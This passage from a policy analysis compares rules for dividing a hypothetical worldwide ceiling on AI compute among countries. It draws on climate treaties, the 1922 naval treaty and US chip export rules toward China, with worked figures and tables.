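China also beat its target. By 2020 its carbon intensity was 48.4 per cent below the 2005 level, according to the Chinese government's *China outperforms its carbon intensity reduction commitment* (2024). But its total greenhouse gas emissions grew by 3.8 per cent a year from 2005 to 2018, or about 62 per cent in all. Global Issues' *China's Carbon Commitment* (2009) had noted that emissions could still rise, and Levi wrote in *Assessing China's Carbon-Cutting Proposal* that the pledge contained no significant new measures.

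Baumert and colleagues argue that intensity targets could lead to stricter limits, because a government that fears a fixed cap will accept only a loose one in case its economy grows faster than expected. The American and Chinese targets don't support that prediction, since the American one was close to the existing trend and China beat its own comfortably. A better argument is that an intensity target shrinks a country's allowance when its economy collapses, whereas a fixed cap leaves it with spare allowances, as happened in Russia. The drawback is that emissions may fall more slowly than output, and then the country misses its target in the years when it can least afford to.

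China's plan for 2026 to 2030 combines the new intensity target with controls on total emissions, which suggests that the government no longer thinks an intensity target is enough.

### Dividing the ceiling by GDP

The next table uses the first reading, which treats GDP as a claim. It adds a division of the 20 million H100-equivalents by GDP at purchasing power parity to the earlier one by GDP at market prices.

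| Allowance (millions of H100-equivalents) | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, market prices | 5.4 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Worldwide, purchasing power | 2.9 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Two parties, market prices | 12.3 | 7.7 | no limit |
| Two parties, purchasing power | 8.6 | 11.4 | no limit |

The American lead of about 1.6 to 1 at market prices becomes a Chinese lead of about 1.3 to 1 at purchasing power parity.

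Both measures of GDP are defensible. Chips trade on a world market in dollars, so GDP at market exchange rates is a better guide to what a country can buy. GDP at purchasing power parity comes closer to the amount of work an economy does, because it adjusts for price differences, such as a hospital visit costing less in Chengdu than in Chicago. An American negotiator could argue that a country's claim to chips should depend on its power to buy them, and a Chinese negotiator could argue that it should depend on the economic activity the chips might support.

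Measuring output at market prices also makes allowances depend on exchange rates. If the yuan lost 10 per cent against the dollar, China's worldwide allowance would fall by about 290,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging over several years would reduce this effect but not remove it.

Even with economic output measured at market prices, a worldwide limit would require the United States to give up about two-thirds of what its large companies held at the end of 2025. China's allowance would be three times its holdings. About 10 million of the 20 million permits would go to countries without the chips to use them, compared with nearly 15 million under equal shares per person.

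The second reading, GDP as ability to pay, can require countries to give up more compute than they have. Suppose the world's stock has reached 32 million H100-equivalents, the earlier estimate for mid-2026, and countries' shares of it have not changed since the end of 2025. The parties must cut 12 million. If they divide the cut by GDP at market prices, the United States gives up 3.2 million and keeps 21.7 million. China would have to give up 2.0 million but has only 1.8 million, and the rest of the world would also have to give up more than it has.

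The formula fails because the United States has about 78 per cent of the chips but only 27 per cent of the world's GDP, so a cut in proportion to GDP would barely reduce its stock. Percentage cuts in proportion to GDP per head work better. The United States would then cut 47 per cent and keep 13.3 million chips, while China would cut 7 per cent and keep 1.7 million. Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity changes these totals only slightly, to 13.7 million and 1.5 million.

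In the example with two emitters, the rich country does better when GDP is treated as a claim, and the poor country does better when it is treated as a duty to cut. With compute, the preferences are reversed. The United States would get 5.4 million under the claim and at least 13 million under either version of the duty, while China would do much better under the claim. China would therefore be arguing against its own interest if it asked for the ability-to-pay rule it might favour for emissions, unless the rule also required the United States to pay for other countries' chips.

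### A limit on compute per dollar of GDP

No government or researcher appears to have proposed an intensity target for compute. At the end of 2025, American companies held about 515 H100-equivalents for every billion dollars of their country's GDP, and Chinese companies about 58. If each country had to cut its own ratio by 18 per cent, as the United States promised for emissions, the gap would remain almost nine to one. Such a target would be a form of grandfathering in which each country's limit rises with its GDP. It would allocate compute by share of GDP only if every country had to meet the same ratio.

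Emissions are a by-product that governments hope to separate from growth. Companies buy chips in order to produce more, so more compute could raise GDP, which would raise the allowance, which would permit more compute. Whether the target still limits anything depends on how strongly output responds. Suppose that output is $Y = B \times C^{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the country's compute, $B$ stands for everything else in the economy, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which GDP rises when compute rises by 1 per cent. Putting this into the target $C = I \times Y$ gives

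$$C = (I \times B)^{\frac{1}{1 - \varepsilon}}$$

If the rest of the economy improves by 10 per cent, permitted compute rises by about 11 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 21 per cent when it is 0.5, and 160 per cent when it is 0.9. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, the formula no longer sets a limit, because each new chip raises output enough to permit at least one more.

Today's economy is probably a long way from that point. If the American ratio were fixed at its end-of-2025 level, each additional H100-equivalent would require another $1.9 million of annual GDP, roughly sixty times the chip's price. If GDP grew by 3 per cent a year, the permitted stock would grow by about 3 per cent a year, while the world's actual stock has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. An intensity target would therefore be a severe limit for the next few years.

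A ceiling tied to GDP would loosen as AI became more capable. If AI systems could do much of the work that people now do, each chip would add far more to GDP and $\varepsilon$ would rise. Those are the systems that worry people who want a ceiling. A ceiling already needs to fall over time because algorithms improve, but this one would rise with the economy. Argentina's square root would help a little, since a country's compute allowance would rise by 41 per cent instead of 100 if AI doubled its GDP.

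## Equal national shares and fixed ratios

A formula could also give every state the same amount, whatever its population or output. Its defenders could appeal to sovereign equality, the principle that gives each country one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. The rule is rare in climate policy, probably because countries differ so much in size. If the 193 UN members shared the ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents equally, each would get about 104,000. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, would have about ten per inhabitant, while the United States would keep less than 1 per cent of what its large companies held at the end of 2025. The 27 members of the European Union would together receive 2.8 million, 27 times as much as China. Any country could also roughly double its allowance by splitting in two.

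### Equal cuts in the MIT calculation

Equal treatment looks less odd when it applies to cuts. In one of the alternatives to Kyoto that Babiker and Eckaus tested in their economic model, countries "share equally in total emissions reductions". Their tables label this rule as equal percentage reductions, and the costs fit that reading better than equal cuts in tonnes. Their figures per person imply a yearly cost of about $11 billion for the United States and $160 million for Chile, whose cost could hardly have been so low if it had to cut as many tonnes.

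The rule would have cost $187 billion in 2010, slightly less than any of the other three alternatives. The industrialised countries' costs would have fallen from $320 billion under Kyoto to $134 billion, while other countries' costs would have risen from $17 billion to $53 billion. The industrialised countries could have paid for that whole increase and still saved about $150 billion. Babiker and Eckaus nevertheless object that the rule ignores historical responsibility and that the same cut costs some countries more than others.

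Poorer countries can make cheap emissions cuts, but compute has no equivalent because most countries have few chips to switch off. An equal percentage cut in every country's holdings would also be grandfathering. Equal treatment of states therefore has to mean equal compute allowances, and the United States government once wrote such an allowance into law.

### Fifty thousand chips for every country

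In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule on worldwide exports of advanced AI chips. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy without limit, while China, Russia and about twenty other states could expect to be refused. For the remaining countries, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave a limit equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips per country.

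The legal figure was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation equalled just under 50,000 H100s. It had to last from 2025 through 2027. Officials would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation, and would refuse them after that.

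A government could double its country's limit to about 100,000 by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and security. Companies had their own ways round the limit:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count.
- A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and 320,000 by the end of 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips would not count against the host country.
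- An approved company from the United States or one of the eighteen partners could place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide computing power in any one country of the middle group, and 25 per cent in the group as a whole.

One approved company could therefore hold more than six times its country's basic allowance. The 50,000 limit was a default for countries and companies that had made no special arrangement with the American government. It applied only to chips covered by American export law, which in practice included nearly all advanced chips.

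About 150 states fell into the middle group. If all of them had filled the basic allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents, they would have held some 7.5 million, more than twice what all owners outside China and the large American companies had at the end of 2025. Most would never have come near the allowance, so the limit mattered to the few with large plans. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer most. Malaysian data centres had a capacity of 100 megawatts in 2023 and were on course for about 3,500 by 2027. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, the basic allowance would use 70 megawatts, or 2 per cent of the 2027 capacity. India, with plans for about 3,000 megawatts, came next. It had the same allowance as Switzerland, which has about 9 million people.

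Harithas also expected bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states, which had backed American security policy but were still left out of the top group. The rule's defenders could argue that few of the affected countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. Harithas thought the insult lay in being told "you are not allowed to try", which is very different from being told you were never going to win. This is an analyst's reading of other governments' interests, but the next administration made a similar complaint on their behalf. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. It criticised the rule for burdening American companies and for downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier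 status".

The formal repeal took another eighteen months. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it came with the rule on rented compute that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also introduced licence requirements, with some exceptions, for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia and Brazil, both high on Harithas's list of losers, therefore became subject to licensing officials' judgement instead of a published limit. Nobody ever had to comply with the flat allowance, so its short life is evidence about diplomacy but provides little evidence about whether such a limit would work.

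CSIS also objected that the allowance would shrink as chips improved. By its conversion, 50,000 H100s are worth about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. The number of chips would fall, but the permitted processing power would stay the same. A country's position relative to others does weaken, because the allowance's share of the world's stock fell from 0.8 per cent at the end of 2024 to 0.25 per cent a year later. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the share would be 0.04 per cent by the end of 2027.

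### Why rivals compare themselves

Suppose the United States could choose between two treaties with the same world total. One gives it 12 units and China 2. The other gives it 14 and China 10, and gives other countries less. If the units are emission permits, the second treaty is better for Americans. They can burn more fuel, and the climate is no worse, because a tonne of emissions does the same damage whoever emits it. American companies might complain about Chinese competitors, but China's permits do not endanger Americans.

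With compute, many American officials would prefer 12 and 2. Phillips-Robins and Tan's *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) points out that a large stock of chips, even second-rate ones, could run military systems, analyse intelligence and control industrial robots. More compute also supports more research on the next generation of AI. Before 2022, they write, American governments tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies, but the Biden administration then decided to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

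If both sides care only about the ratio, any improvement for one is a loss for the other. Two countries negotiating over emissions can both gain by agreeing on a looser total or by trading permits, but neither helps when the dispute is over who leads. Rivals who have settled on a ratio, however, can agree to large cuts fairly easily, since halving both stocks leaves the ratio unchanged. Third countries also matter more, because chips in Japan or Britain would probably help the United States in a crisis, and a Chinese negotiator would want to count them.

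A fixed ratio between two countries' computing power does not limit the total, since both could double their stock every year and stay at 10 to 1. The absolute amount matters if the main worry is one dangerous system being built anywhere. A country with a million H100-equivalents could train a very capable model whether its rival has 2 million or 20 million. A treaty between the United States and China would probably need both a ratio, to address the governments' fear of each other, and a ceiling, to address fear of the technology itself.

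### Battleships at 5 to 5 to 3

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined fixed national shares with a size limit on each ship. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then decided wars at sea. He also proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap a total of 66 capital ships, afloat or under construction. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The first three figures are in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty also limited any one capital ship to 35,000 tons, whichever country owned it, much like a per-run threshold on AI training.

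Hughes took existing strength as his basis, which is grandfathering, and the delegations immediately disagreed about how to measure it. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done on them, while the Japanese wanted to count only finished ships, which would have given Japan a larger share. Negotiators on compute would face the same question over chips that have left the factory but aren't running yet.

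Japan asked for a fleet with 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Its naval planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending one. At a ratio of 7 to 10, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, but at 6 to 10 it would be 67 per cent stronger. The planners therefore believed that a difference of ten percentage points, which would be minor in a climate negotiation, decided whether Japan could defend itself.

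Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for concessions outside the formula. The United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain agreed not to build any in Hong Kong. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, the American fleet would have been much less dangerous near Japan than its tonnage suggested. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, and in exchange the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two. It also helped that American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew the Japanese government would settle for 60 per cent if it had to.

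The limits on capital ships held for nearly fifteen years, but they pushed competition into ships that the treaty did not limit. France refused to extend the ratios to smaller vessels, and the navies built large cruisers instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but held it to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers had resented the 60 per cent ratio from the start. In 1934 Japan demanded parity through a common upper limit. The United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would end the first treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

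The ratio alone does not explain this. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations, and a government on that course might have left any arms treaty. The ratio was arguably a good deal for Japan, because American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's by far more than 5 to 3. But a fixed ratio gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a number to campaign against, and parity was the obvious demand.

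For compute, the most likely counterpart to the bases is access to chips. The United States could offer to sell China more of them, or to relax its controls on chipmaking equipment, in return for a lower Chinese ratio. The parallel is weaker on timing, because the 1922 treaty required a battleship to serve twenty years before its owner could replace it, so the balance changed slowly, whereas most of the world's AI compute is less than a year old. Any ratio close to what each country owns now would also be far harsher for China than the one Japan disliked, since American companies owned about 14 times as much compute as Chinese ones at the end of 2025.

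### Half of what Americans buy

The United States wrote a ratio into its own chip controls in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let exporters apply to sell China the Nvidia H200 and other chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. Officials would judge each application individually instead of presuming a refusal. Among other conditions, the exporter had to show that

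$$E_k \leq 0.5 \times U_k$$

where $U_k$ is the total processing power of product $k$ shipped to customers for use in the United States since it went on sale, and $E_k$ is the total sent to China and Macau. The Bureau wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

The inequality limits sales of a product, regardless of China's total stock of computing power. The number of H200s an exporter may sell does not depend on how many chips Huawei makes, smugglers bring in or Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. Each further product the American government allows has its own 50 per cent limit, so if every American chip qualified, China could buy half as much compute as American customers do, on top of whatever it made itself.

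CNAS estimated that the limit would let China buy 850,000 H200s, since Nvidia had sold about 2 million, some 85 per cent of them to American customers. A similar chip from AMD brought the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, and licensing the older chips that the rule covered would raise it to 2.3 million. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100 but more memory, so these figures convert one for one to H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If nobody bought anything else, the smaller purchase would reduce the American lead in owned compute from 14 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and the larger one would reduce it to between 4 and 5 to 1.

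American customers had mostly moved on to newer chips, so $U_k$ for the H200 had almost stopped rising and the permitted sales were close to a fixed amount. CNAS noted that the American lead would then widen again as long as American compute kept growing about threefold a year. The limit also bound only the exporters. CNAS described the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration could change it or approve more exports at any time, whereas the naval powers had to give two years' notice.

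### Managing the total

Phillips-Robins and Tan think the government chose the wrong quantity to control. Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary on export controls, but in the article they accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips. They estimate the American lead in total compute at 9 to 1 to 12 to 1 and would aim for perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. They would limit sales to chips no better than those Chinese companies can already buy widely at home. They report that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants a stricter version that allows sales only while the lead is at least 10 to 1.

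Either plan sets the permitted sales at

$$E = \frac{S_{US}}{R} - S_{CN}$$

where $S_{US}$ and $S_{CN}$ are the two countries' total stocks and $R$ is the target ratio. Here, unlike in the January rule, every chip that China makes or smuggles reduces what it may buy. With the ownership figures for the end of 2025 and a target of 9, the United States could sell China about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Once the median estimate of smuggled chips goes into China's stock, the result falls just below zero and sales stop. The answer is similarly fragile under a target of 10, which gives 450,000 without the smuggled chips and none with them.

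Phillips-Robins and Tan admit that the count is the weak point. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. Huawei's best chip has roughly three quarters of an H100's processing power, so the estimates could differ by as much as 450,000 H100-equivalents, or two fifths of all the computing power that Chinese companies owned. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to publish an estimate each year. Phillips-Robins and Tan answer that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one wrong figure would determine a whole year's orders for chips that last several years. They would rather decide in advance which mistake is worse and set the ratio accordingly. A government that feared Chinese progress more than lost sales would choose a higher ratio.

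The plan is still a policy for one country, the United States. If China's own factories pushed its total past the target, the formula would stop American sales but could not remove any chips from China. The plan also sets no ceiling, so if the American stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, China's permitted total would too.

### Parity and two other ratios under the ceiling

A treaty ceiling would close both gaps. The table shows 20 million H100-equivalents divided between the United States and China equally, at the naval ratio of 5 to 3, and at 9 to 1, the upper end of Phillips-Robins and Tan's target. Changes are measured from the chips that large American companies and Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips.

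| Ratio, US to China | US allowance (millions) | China allowance (millions) | Change for US | Change for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | −5.7 | +8.9 |
| 5 to 3 | 12.5 | 7.5 | −3.2 | +6.4 |
| 9 to 1 | 18.0 | 2.0 | +2.3 | +0.9 |

The 5 to 3 ratio gives nearly the same split as GDP at market prices, which produced 12.3 and 7.7 million. A negotiator who wanted that result could therefore defend it with either an economic argument or a naval precedent.

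In mid-2026, the estimated stocks are about 25 million chips in the United States and 1.8 million in China. With these stocks, the United States would have to give up chips under all three ratios, from 28 per cent of its stock at 9 to 1 to 60 per cent at parity. China would be close to its limit at 9 to 1.

China could not fill the larger allowances soon. Averaging two forecasts, CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. At that rate, China would take 23 years to go from 1.12 million to parity, and 16 years to reach 7.5 million. Output would presumably grow, but for some years equal allowances would give China equal computing power only if the United States sold it millions of chips. Otherwise the two countries could be equal only if the United States came down to China's 1.12 million. The combined ceiling would then be 2.2 million, and American companies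 would have to switch off 93 per cent of their chips.

Whether a ratio of 9 to 1 would be a gain or a loss for China can depend on how a treaty counts chips. The current ratio is 14 to 1 when chips are counted by owner, and roughly 9 to 1 when smuggled chips are added. But it is about 7 to 1 by territory, and between 5 and 6 to 1 with rented compute included. On either of those last two counts, 9 to 1 would require China to accept a larger gap than it already has, even though the ratio's American supporters see it as a modest concession.

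Parity avoids that dispute because neither side needs a baseline to claim half, but it makes cheating more dangerous. If China hid a million H100-equivalents under a 9 to 1 treaty, it would have 3 million against the United States' 18 million and still trail by 6 to 1. Under parity, hiding a million would put either country 10 per cent ahead. Parity would therefore require much more accurate inspections than an unequal split.

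## Common but differentiated responsibilities, from Kyoto's lists to Paris pledges

The climate treaties vary both the kind and the amount of duty each country takes on, whereas a ratio or a population formula varies only the amount. Some countries accept limits, while others accept none, accept them years later, or write their own. Diplomats justify these differences with a principle called common but differentiated responsibilities.

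### Two grounds and two lists

Article 3 of the 1992 climate convention commits governments to act in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries share the duty because everyone depends on the same atmosphere. Under the article, a country has a larger duty if it has emitted more, and so bears more responsibility for the problem, or if it is richer, and so is more capable of doing something about it.

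Müller (2002), in *The Global Climate Change Regime*, explains how the negotiators turned these grounds into two lists of countries. Annex I names the industrialised countries, which had emitted five times as much as the developing world over the previous century. They agreed to a non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by the end of the 1990s. Annex II names only the affluent members of that group, which also have to help vulnerable developing countries pay for adapting to climate change. Russia is on Annex I but not on Annex II, because it had emitted a great deal but could not afford to pay for others.

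In 1992 the countries with large past emissions were mostly the rich ones, so negotiators could avoid choosing between past emissions and wealth as grounds for assigning responsibility. They conflict for a country like Qatar, which is rich but has a small share of past emissions. The convention does not specify how to weigh the two grounds. Claussen and McNeilly (1998) note in *Equity & Global Climate Change* that the convention raises fairness between countries without defining it, and that the International Court of Justice had also recognised no precise guidelines for defining equity.

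### Kyoto's list and the American Senate

In Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate binding limits for Annex I countries and "not introduce any new commitments" for other countries. The Kyoto Protocol followed this mandate, so its percentage limits apply only to industrialised countries.

In July 1997, before the negotiators reached Kyoto, the United States Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution said the United States should not sign any protocol that limited the emissions of Annex I countries unless the protocol also set specific, scheduled limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. When President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001, he complained that it exempted 80 per cent of the world,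 including China and India.

Müller's 2002 figures gave some support to the exemption. China had no limit, yet by the end of the 1990s its emissions were 9 per cent below their 1996 peak, while its economy kept growing by 7 to 9 per cent a year. American emissions were about 12 per cent above the 1990 level. But the Chinese decline did not last, which partly supports the senators' worry about leaving developing countries out.

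The list was also hard to update. South Korea joined the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, in 1996 but stayed off Annex I, and the convention sets no income level at which a country moves from one group to the other. Claussen and McNeilly, who ran an American climate policy centre, proposed replacing the two groups with three, based on each country's responsibility for past and future emissions, its standard of living, and how cheaply it could cut emissions. Countries high on both responsibility and living standards "must act now". Countries low on at least two of the three measures "could act now", if feasible. Those in between "should act now, but differently". Claussen and McNeilly did not expect Kyoto's targets to set a precedent for developing countries, because governments had bargained over the targets without applying stated criteria.

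### Later dates for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, sets different deadlines for different countries. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay compliance for ten years. In 1990 the parties set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China then joined the protocol in 1991, and India in 1992.

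The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended this approach to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used in cooling. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Each country's baseline is

$$B = \bar{F} + k \times H$$

where $\bar{F}$ is its average yearly use of HFCs over three base years, and $H$ is its baseline for an older family of chemicals, HCFCs, that HFCs often replace. Both are measured by their warming effect. The fraction $k$ determines how much extra a country gets for the older chemicals. The amendment also has a slightly different schedule for Russia and four of its neighbours.

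| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base years for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added ($k$) | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at the baseline | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut of 10% | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

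Suppose two countries each have an HCFC baseline of 100 units, and each uses 40 units of HFCs a year in 2011–2013 and 80 in 2020–2022. The developed country's baseline is 40 + 15 = 55, and the developing country's is 80 + 65 = 145. In 2024, when a second cut brings developed countries to 60 per cent of their baselines, the developed country may use 33 units and the developing country 145. After all the cuts, they may use about 8 and 29 units respectively. The developing country gets extra time and, because its baseline is later and more generous, a permanent allowance about 3.5 times as large.

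The parties chose 2020–2022 as base years in 2016, so companies and governments could know in advance which years would count. A country on China's schedule that used one extra unit in each of those three years would gain a total of 16.4 units of allowance from 2024 through 2044.

Still, the Senate accepted later deadlines for developing countries after opposing their exemption under Kyoto. In September 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, although China had accepted a baseline nine years later than the American one. American chemical companies made the substitutes and supported the treaty, and countries outside it face a ban on HFC trade from 2033, so senators might not accept the same terms for other goods. They also voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country and should lose that status under the protocol.

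### Pledges that each country writes for itself

The Paris Agreement kept the principle but added the words "in the light of different national circumstances", which the American and Chinese governments had used in a joint announcement in 2014. Every party, rich or poor, writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and every five years submits a new one that is supposed to go further than the last. The parties also review their collective progress every five years. A committee can advise a country that falls behind but cannot penalise it.

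The Paris Agreement keeps only a mild difference between rich and poor countries. Developed countries "should" take the lead with targets for their whole economies, and developing countries are encouraged to follow over time. A late draft said "shall", but American lawyers objected that a binding duty might have required the Senate's approval, and the conference corrected the text. Presidents Obama and Biden joined without a Senate vote by relying on the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously (AP, *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world*, 2026). Global emissions have continued to rise since 2015.

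The International Court of Justice gave the principle its fullest legal interpretation in an advisory opinion of July 2025. The opinion is not binding, but it narrows the freedom that the Paris Agreement seems to give countries in setting their pledges. The court held that each pledge must reflect a country's highest possible ambition, and that countries outside the climate treaties still have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. It also interpreted the words about national circumstances to mean that a country's status as developed or developing depends on its present situation and can change.

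The United States is leaving both the Paris Agreement and the 1992 convention. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) gives 27 January 2026 as the date of withdrawal from Paris, and its 2026 notice of the same title gives 27 February 2027 for the convention. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the only country to have announced that it will leave. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* quotes the White House's complaint that many of the bodies the country is quitting "promote radical climate policies".

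America's absence may not be permanent. Its government sent no delegation to the climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, but lawmakers and governors there promised a return to Paris "with humility" after the Democrats' gains in Congress (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so once the withdrawal from the convention takes effect, a future president would have to rejoin it first. Lawyers disagree on whether the Senate's 1992 vote would still cover rejoining.

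### Exempting countries with little compute

A compute ceiling modeled on Kyoto's list would apply only to countries with holdings above a certain level. That makes sense for most of the world, since inspectors would gain little from counting chips in a country as small as Tuvalu. But if each of the 191 United Nations members other than the United States and China could hold 50,000 H100-equivalents without restriction, together they could hold 9.6 million, nearly half of the hypothetical ceiling of 20 million. Few would come close to 50,000, but negotiators would have to keep some of the total in reserve.

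China's status would depend on where the treaty drew the line and how it counted chips. A line at 2 million H100-equivalents would exempt China unless the treaty counted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Suppose that happened and the United States froze its holdings at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If China's stock started at 1.12 million and grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world's has, it would overtake the American stock in just under three years. If China could add only 390,000 a year, which is what CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026, it would need 37 years. The danger to the United States therefore depends mostly on whether chips that American companies could no longer install would go to exempt countries instead. Export controls could block some of those chips, but they would also make the exemption worth less to China.

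A Kyoto-style exemption would leave out countries that could also matter as hosts for AI training, such as India and Singapore. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that such countries could influence whether catastrophic AI gets built, because developers may train it in their data centres and because their own companies can adapt openly released models. They note that India had already built 18 supercomputers, four of them among the world's top 500.

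One answer is to exempt small systems instead of poor countries. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) models his proposal on the banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, which set extra standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. His rules would cover AI systems trained with at least $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP that also show abilities well beyond earlier ones. The same rules would apply to American, Chinese and European models, which he thinks makes them negotiable between rivals. He adds that avoiding a catastrophe does not meaningfully constrain any country's development. This is a good argument for a uniform threshold per training run, but it doesn't help divide a national ceiling, which does restrict ordinary uses.

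### Extra years for countries that are catching up

A grace period like Kigali's would set the American baseline now and the Chinese one later. The gap between the dates would matter far more for chips than it did for HFCs. The table shows what China's baseline would be under three assumptions about growth, if the United States' baseline is its holdings at the end of 2025 and China's is its holdings three years later.

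| China's growth, 2026 to 2028 | China's baseline (millions) | American baseline (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 390,000 H100-equivalents a year from its own factories | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Stock doubles every year | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold every year | 17.5 | 15.7 |

Over a nine-year gap like Kigali's, a stock of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year would multiply about 3,800 times. No American government would sign a treaty that could leave the ratio of American to Chinese computing power anywhere between 7 to 1 and parity, and China would have a strong reason to buy every chip it could before its limit took effect.

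A grace period that ends at an amount would be safer than one that ends on a date. It could work like Montreal's threshold of 0.3 kilograms per person. A country would be free to add chips until it reached the worldwide average, which is 2.4 H100-equivalents per thousand people under a ceiling of 20 million. China's limit would be 3.4 million, the same as its allowance under equal shares per person. It would reach that in about six years at its factories' forecast output for 2026, or in under two if its stock doubled every year. The United Arab Emirates' limit would be 27,000, so the Gulf states would no longer get the most generous terms, which they got at Kigali because their hot climate counted for more than their wealth.

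Under the ceiling, however, China's growth from 1.1 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents would have to be offset by cuts elsewhere. If the United States gave up the full 2.3 million, its allowance would fall from 15.6 to 13.3 million, or about 15 per cent. That cut is far smaller than under any rule based on population or GDP, but the arrangement provides nothing for India or the rest of the world.

### Self-set compute ceilings

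Under a Paris-style agreement, each government would announce its own compute ceiling and defend it at regular reviews. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), by the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio, proposes something close to this for AI in general. She likes the climate agreement's voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation, but learns from nuclear treaties that testing, limits and verification have to make up for weak trust. Her shared rules cover safety tests, incident reports and thresholds for closer scrutiny, but not national amounts of compute.

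If governments chose their own amounts, each would presumably use the rule that gave it the most. The United States would pledge its grandfathered 15.6 million. China would prefer GDP at purchasing power parity, which gives it 3.9 million. The rest of the world would do best under equal shares per person, with 15.7 million. The pledges would add up to about 35 million, 76 per cent more than the ceiling.

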